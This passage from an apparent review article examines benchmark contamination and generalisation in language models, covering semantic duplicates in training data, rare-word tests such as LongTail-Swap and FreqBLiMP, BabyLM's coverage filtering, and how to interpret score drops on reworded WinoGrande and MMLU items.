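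Qwen3.8-27B guessed the hidden word 43% to 70% of the time on the sentence-pair tests. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23% to 35%. On a single-sentence test, which had no second sentence to copy from, the rate barely changed (13.8% and 13.6%). The remaining correct guesses don't prove a leak either, because a good model can often infer a missing word from its context.

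*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) calls this kind of overlap *derivative* contamination and points out that keeping a test secret doesn't prevent it. Its example is a private medical test based on published case reports. A model that remembers a case report could answer a question about the diagnosis without reasoning from the symptoms. Remembering the passage should help much less in ANLI and BoolQ, because the prompt includes it.

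Talman and Chatzikyriakidis damaged the items, for example by removing all the nouns, and found no sign that having the premises in the corpus helped the models. Accuracy fell about as much on items with premises in the corpus as on the rest. Seven of 80 such comparisons showed a difference beyond the 95% interval, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four. This doesn't rule out a small advantage on the undamaged test.

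### Duplicates and ordinary teaching text

One objection to meaning-based searches is that they don't clearly separate duplicates from ordinary exercises on the same topic. The orchard problem takes the same steps as the bakery question, but its story, numbers and answer are different, so a teacher would consider it practice.

Many of the duplicates in Olmo 3's data are of this kind. Spiesberger and colleagues sorted 2,350 pairs by type. In 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs, the two texts described different problems with the same algorithm. Paraphrases in the same language made up only 9.9% and 19.3%, respectively.

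In one MBPP pair, the test task is to find the largest difference between the numbers of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The training text is a standard exercise in finding the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. The same procedure solves both if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1. Spotting this is arguably the hard part of the test task, and the exercise doesn't teach it.

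The instructions for judging CodeForces pairs make the boundary even less clear. The criterion was whether seeing the training text could help solve the test problem, and any good textbook could do that. The instructions excluded pairs that shared only a common technique, and the recheck required the training text to supply an important insight for a major part of the problem, but "important" and "major" are matters of degree. Without the same-algorithm pairs, 36.8% of the CodeForces pairs and 57.1% of the MBPP pairs would remain.

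In Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments, duplicates raised scores and near neighbors mostly didn't, which is some evidence that the distinction matters in practice. However, the duplicates they trained on were paraphrases, alternative solutions and retold stories, which are much closer to the test items than the orchard problem is to the bakery question. Nobody has measured how same-algorithm pairs, the most common type in the corpus, affect scores by themselves.

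Angulo and colleagues suggest a cleaner rule, under which overlap is direct contamination if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented it. By this rule, the bakery worksheet is direct contamination if its author reworded the test question, but not if a teacher wrote the same problem independently. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because the worksheet would be identical in both cases. In an earlier version of their study, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that duplicates can arise independently.

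It may be better to treat contamination as a matter of degree. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) does this by scoring whole datasets. Datasets in a model's training text consistently score close to 100%, while some that only resemble the training text reach about 60%.

For meaning-based searches, the equivalent is to report the number of duplicates of each type, so that readers can decide which ones undermine a particular conclusion. MBPP includes tasks such as flattening a nested list and calculating the volume of a sphere, which appear in many programming lessons. A model that learned these tasks from such lessons has a skill that MBPP is meant to test, but its score is poor evidence that it could devise an algorithm for an unfamiliar problem.

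## Tests that change the words and keep the task

A model that has learned a skill should keep most of its score when a test asks for the same skill in different words. Some researchers check this by replacing common words with rare ones, and others reword whole questions. Scores usually fall, but the reason is often unclear because new wording can also make a question harder.

### Sentence pairs built from a corpus's rare words

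*LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) builds tests from the rare words in two BabyLM training corpora, one of 10 million words and one of 100 million. It groups nouns and verbs by how often they occur, from once to 512 times or more. A rare form of a common word does not count as rare.

Llama 3.1 405B then wrote a sentence for each word. The researchers paired sentences whose target words had similar counts and the same part of speech, and swapped those words. For example, "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea" become "The boat is sleeping on the mat" and "The cat is sailing on the sea". A model should assign the original sentences a higher probability. Together, the two original sentences contain the same words as the two swapped ones, so a general preference for frequent words doesn't help.

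A word that occurs only once may appear in a sentence that reveals little about its meaning. To remove impossible items, the researchers showed Llama a sentence from the corpus with the word replaced by "blick", an invented word, and asked which of two test sentences used "blick" correctly. They kept a set of four sentences only if Llama was right about both words with the options in both orders, which random guessing would achieve for one set in 16.

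That procedure produces the word-meaning subtest. A second subtest swaps forms of one word, such as "sleep" and "sleeping", and a third tests agreement, as in "The strategist analyzes" and "The strategists analyze". Algayres and colleagues ran all three on eight model designs, each in a 10-million-word and a 100-million-word version. The table shows how closely accuracy follows word frequency and how much accuracy drops from the most frequent group to the rarest.

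| Subtest | Rank correlation, 10M words | Rank correlation, 100M words | Drop, 10M words (points) | Drop, 100M words (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 31.9 | 29.1 |
| Word form | 0.98 | 0.93 | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Agreement | 0.90 | 0.48 | 12.6 | 7.9 |

The 0.48 for agreement rests on only 11 groups and could easily be chance (p = 0.35).

The sets of four were necessary. With ordinary pairs, the correlation for word form was 0.56 in the 10-million-word setting and −0.34 in the other setting. The frequencies of the two forms apparently influenced the models' choices and hid the effect of how well the models had learned the word.

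Agreement may depend less on frequency because many tokenisers split off the plural "-s", which is common even when the noun is rare. Algayres and colleagues tested this by training models on whole words, word pieces or single characters. The character models did best on the two grammatical subtests and lost little accuracy there on rare words, but they still lost a lot on the meaning of rare words. The whole-word model trained on 100 million words scored at chance on the meaning of words it had seen once, although those words count as covered.

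The results also complicate UCE's reliance on relative frequency. Among rare words with the same count, models did better on those from the larger corpus. But UCE assigns 3.3 bits more to a word that occurs eight times in 100 million words than to one that occurs eight times in 10 million, so it would rate the first word as less familiar. The comparison between corpora is rough because the two settings test different words.

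Models seem to do worse on rare words partly because they lack knowledge that a single example can supply. When Algayres and colleagues put a corpus sentence containing the rare word in front of each test sentence, accuracy on the meaning of words seen fewer than eight times rose by about five points on average. The same addition usually lowered accuracy on more frequent words and on the grammatical subtests.

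### The same grammar with rarer words

LongTail-Swap tests rare and common words in different sentences. The sentence for "spectrography" is about the chemical composition of a planet, and it may be harder than a sentence about a cup for reasons unrelated to word frequency. A stricter test would put common and rare words in turn into the same sentence.

*Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation*, a paper by White and Arase for a Japanese language-processing conference in March 2026, uses a reworded version of BLiMP. BLiMP is a collection of English sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Irene hired that man" and "Irene hired those man". White and Arase replaced most nouns, verbs and adjectives but kept the grammatical contrast, so the correct sentence became "Irene revitalized that procurator". Their common replacements occur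 about 4 to 100 times per million words of general English, the rare ones 0.16 to 1 times, and the rarest 0.016 to 0.1 times.

| Words in the pairs | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Llama 3.2 1B (%) | Llama 3.2 3B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BLiMP | 79.7 | 80.4 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| Common replacements | 72.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 | 75.3 |
| Rare replacements | 71.7 | 72.8 | 71.5 | 75.6 |
| Rarest replacements | 70.8 | 71.9 | 70.5 | 74.9 |

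Replacing BLiMP's words with other common words lowered scores by about 7 points. Using words roughly 500 times rarer lowered them by only another 0.4 to 2.2 points. Without the common-word replacements, the researchers would have seen a drop of 7 to 9 points and could have attributed all of it to rarity. They suggest that much of the first drop comes from less natural sentences, because some word combinations, such as "hire men", are more common than others, such as "revitalize procurators".

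The effect of rarity differed between grammatical phenomena. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Phenomenon | Common replacements (%) | Rarest replacements (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("that man") | 89.1 | 85.5 | −3.6 |
| Argument structure (which objects a verb takes) | 63.8 | 60.3 | −3.5 |
| Island effects (limits on forming questions) | 63.0 | 59.7 | −3.3 |
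| Binding (what a pronoun can refer to) | 73.9 | 70.9 | −3.1 |
| Reflexives ("herself", "themselves") | 95.8 | 95.8 | −0.1 |
| Subject and verb | 77.7 | 77.9 | +0.3 |
| Control and raising ("tough to work with") | 74.1 | 76.9 | +2.8 |

Word rarity made almost no difference to scores on subject-verb agreement, which fits LongTail-Swap's weak result for agreement. But scores on determiner-noun agreement fell the most, by 0.5 to 5.2 points depending on the model.

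The models found whole sentences much less probable as the words got rarer, but their preference for the grammatical sentence hardly changed. White and Arase measure this preference as

margin = log P(grammatical sentence) − log P(ungrammatical sentence)

Suppose two sentences have log-probabilities of −30 and −33 with common words, and −45 and −48 with rare ones. The margin is 3 in both cases because the rare words lower both log-probabilities by 15. The same can happen under likelihood scoring when all the answer options share the question's rare words. A benchmark can therefore have a high UCE even if the unfamiliar words don't affect which option the model picks.

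The two frequency studies agree better than they appear to, because they define "rare" differently. LongTail-Swap's rarest words occurred once or never in a small corpus. The rarest FreqBLiMP words occur at least 16 times per billion words, or about 160,000 times in 10 trillion words, which is a plausible size for Llama 3.1's training text. White and Arase took their frequencies from a general word list, not from the models' training corpora, so the true counts are unknown. Their results show that models still handle grammar well when the words are uncommon in English, but probably not that they do so when they have hardly seen the words.

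### Removing rare words to make a test fair

BabyLM's organisers use word coverage to remove test examples containing words that are too rare in the training text. In the first round, every word had to occur at least twice in the 10-million-word corpus, even for models trained on 100 million words. The organisers released the remaining examples as *BabyLM Evaluation Data* (2023).

A rule like this removes long examples much more often than short ones. If one word in 100 fails the test, a ten-word sentence has about a 90% chance of surviving and a 120-word passage about 30%. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* reports that BoolQ, whose questions come with passages, kept 2,072 of its 9,427 training examples, while CoLA, which tests whether single sentences are acceptable English, kept 8,164 of 8,551. RTE, which tests inference between short texts, had only 99 test examples left, so a score of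 60% would have a standard error of about five percentage points.

BabyLM's organisers treat low coverage as a flaw in the test, while critics of web-trained models worry that coverage is too high. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different conclusions. The organisers want to measure how well a model learns from the text it was given, and test words missing from that text interfere with the measurement. A developer who claims that a model copes with unfamiliar material has to keep the unfamiliar words in the test.

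The filter also removes the words on which models differ most. On LongTail-Swap's word-meaning subtest, the gap between the best and worst models trained on 100 million words was 3.8 times as wide for the rarest words as for the most frequent. About two thirds of BLiMP's pairs depend on words that occur at least 512 times in those 100 million words, so BLiMP can barely show such differences even without a filter.

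Invented words are another way to treat all models equally. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers left out tasks that models could not reasonably learn from the training text, and added some with made-up words. In one, a model chooses a past tense for "veed", such as "veeded" or "ved", and scores higher the more closely its preferences match people's. Because the verb is invented, the model can't have memorised its past tense. Scores didn't change over the first 10 to 50 million words of training and then began to rise, which the organisers tentatively interpret as a move toward true generalisation.

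The BabyLM competition also keeps some tasks secret until shortly before the deadline, so that entrants can't tune their models to them. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) continues this practice and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

### WinoGrande with the blank moved

Rewording a whole question changes much more than word frequency. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) reworded the validation set of WinoGrande, in which a model fills a blank with one of two options. A typical item, adapted from a classic example, would be "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because the _ was too big". The researchers dropped 82 of the 1,267 items as defective. They generated rewordings with five language models, chose the best, and corrected 433 by hand.

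All ten models tested, from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OPT families, did worse on the reworded items, by 6 to 12 points. The best model, Llama 2 70B, fell from 78% to 70% accuracy, where chance is 50%. It lost the most on items that need social knowledge (11 points) or numerical knowledge (10 points), and only 4 or 5 points on items that need physical, spatial or temporal knowledge. The two smallest OPT models improved slightly on temporal items, but they were close to chance there.

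Copies of the exact items explain almost none of this. Gevers and colleagues found 22 of the items in RedPajama, the corpus they checked for Llama 1. That is 1.7% of the set, so those items could account for at most 1.7 points. They found none in the Pile, but Pythia 12B, which was trained on it, still fell from 63% to 52%. They searched only for complete items and would have missed reworded ones.

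The researchers also applied the rewording to two samples of 100 items, one from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers are private, and one from the older Winograd Schema Challenge, much of which is in common training corpora. Their results, averaged over the ten models, are as follows.

| Items | Original (%) | Reworded (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande validation set | 68.7 | 59.4 | 9.3 |
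| WinoGrande test set (sample) | 67.9 | 58.5 | 9.4 |
| Winograd Schema Challenge (sample) | 81.9 | 58.0 | 23.9 |

The first two drops are nearly the same, which is good evidence that leaked answers didn't cause the loss on the validation set. Scores on the Winograd items fell by 14.5 points more than scores on the WinoGrande test items, and memorisation may be the reason. But scores on the reworded items were all 58% or 59%, not far above guessing. If the rewording leaves the models little information they can use, the test with the highest original score will show the largest drop, whether or not its answers leaked.

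A change in scoring is another possible cause. In the original format, the examiner inserts each option and adds up the log-probabilities of the words that follow it, here "was too big", which are the same for both options. Gevers and colleagues moved the blank to the end of the sentence, where nothing follows it, so they had to score the option itself. The frequency and length of "trophy" and "suitcase" can then affect the result directly, as they can in the cloze format. Gevers and colleagues consider the new method a better measure of whether a model understands the reference, and suggest that it could explain the drop. Because the scoring changed along with the wording, their result can't show how much the wording alone matters.

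### MMLU before and after rewording

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tested six models released in 2024 and 2025 on 100 MMLU questions from six subjects and on two GPT-4o rewrites of each question, with the same scoring throughout. One rewrite was a paraphrase, and the other replaced the names of key people or things with descriptions. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the original questions, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the versions with descriptions.

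| Subject | Original (%) | With descriptions (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US history | 82.3 | 80.2 | 2.1 |
| Mathematics | 41.6 | 36.5 | 5.1 |
| Biology | 79.2 | 70.8 | 8.3 |
| Computer science | 67.7 | 54.1 | 13.5 |
| Law | 63.5 | 43.7 | 19.8 |
| Ethics | 61.5 | 41.6 | 19.8 |

These drops by subject average 11.5 points, but the scores for each model give an average drop of 7.0. With equal numbers of questions per subject, the two figures should agree. The error is probably in the original scores of GPT-4o (58.8%) and GPT-4o-mini (52.9%), which, unlike every other model score, don't correspond to a whole number of right answers out of 96. To match the subject averages, the two models would need an average of about 69% on the original questions. A mistake in the data may therefore explain why the descriptions don't appear to lower GPT-4o's score (58.8% before, 59.4% after).

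DeepSeek-R1's results are also hard to believe, because it scored 29.2% on the original questions, when guessing would give 25%. Reddy M and Karmakar think it memorised MMLU in a "distributed" form, but a simpler explanation for such a low score from a strong reasoning model would be that a program misread its answers.

They attribute the drops in law and ethics to contamination because, they say, these subjects are among the most contaminated. Their own web search gives little support for this. It covered only nine questions per subject, and neither of the subjects they reworded, professional law and moral scenarios, is among the 15 with the highest contamination rates. They cite accounting and philosophy instead. They also deliberately used different questions for the search and the rewording, so nobody can check whether scores dropped on the questions they found online.

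Faulty rewrites could produce drops of this size. With 16 or 17 questions per subject, each question is worth about six points, so three spoiled questions would lower the score by 18 or 19 points if all the models had answered them correctly before. Law and ethics questions seem especially easy to spoil, because the right answer often depends on exactly what someone did or knew, and a vaguer description of the person or act can change it.

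### How to read a drop

A drop in score after rewording has at least three possible causes, and each needs a different check. The model may have memorised the original wording, it may have learned too little about the new words, or the new question may be harder or wrong.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised wording | Reword similar questions that are absent from the training text | A smaller drop on the absent questions |
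| Weak knowledge of the new words | Explain the words in the prompt, or show them in a sentence | Most of the lost accuracy returns |
| A harder or faulty question | Have people answer both versions | People do worse on the new version too |

To measure the effect of rare words, the researcher also needs a version reworded with different common words, like White and Arase's. The effect of rarity is the difference in scores between the two reworded versions, not the difference from the original. The researcher should score all versions the same way and have more than one writer produce them, so that one writer's habits don't determine the result.

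Many drops in accuracy after rewording are uncertain because the tests have few questions. The same model answers both versions, so the uncertainty depends on how many questions it gets right in only one of them. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in both versions and gets 15 right only in the original wording and 8 right only in the new wording. Its accuracy falls by 7 points, but the standard error of that difference is about √(15 + 8) = 4.8 points, so chance could easily explain the drop. Testing more models on the same 100 questions doesn't fully solve this, because a badly reworded question can mislead all of them.

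If rewording the questions doesn't lower a model's score, the model may still have trained on the test material. Its training data may have included semantic duplicates, which ask the same questions in other words, so rewording may not affect its score. Rewording detects dependence on particular words but can't distinguish a general skill from familiarity with the underlying problem.

Rewording the questions would be more informative for models like Kim and colleagues', which differ only in their training text. Any extra difficulty in the new questions would affect both models, so a researcher could ignore the drop in scores and check whether the gap between the models remained. The new questions would have to be easy enough that neither model was guessing.
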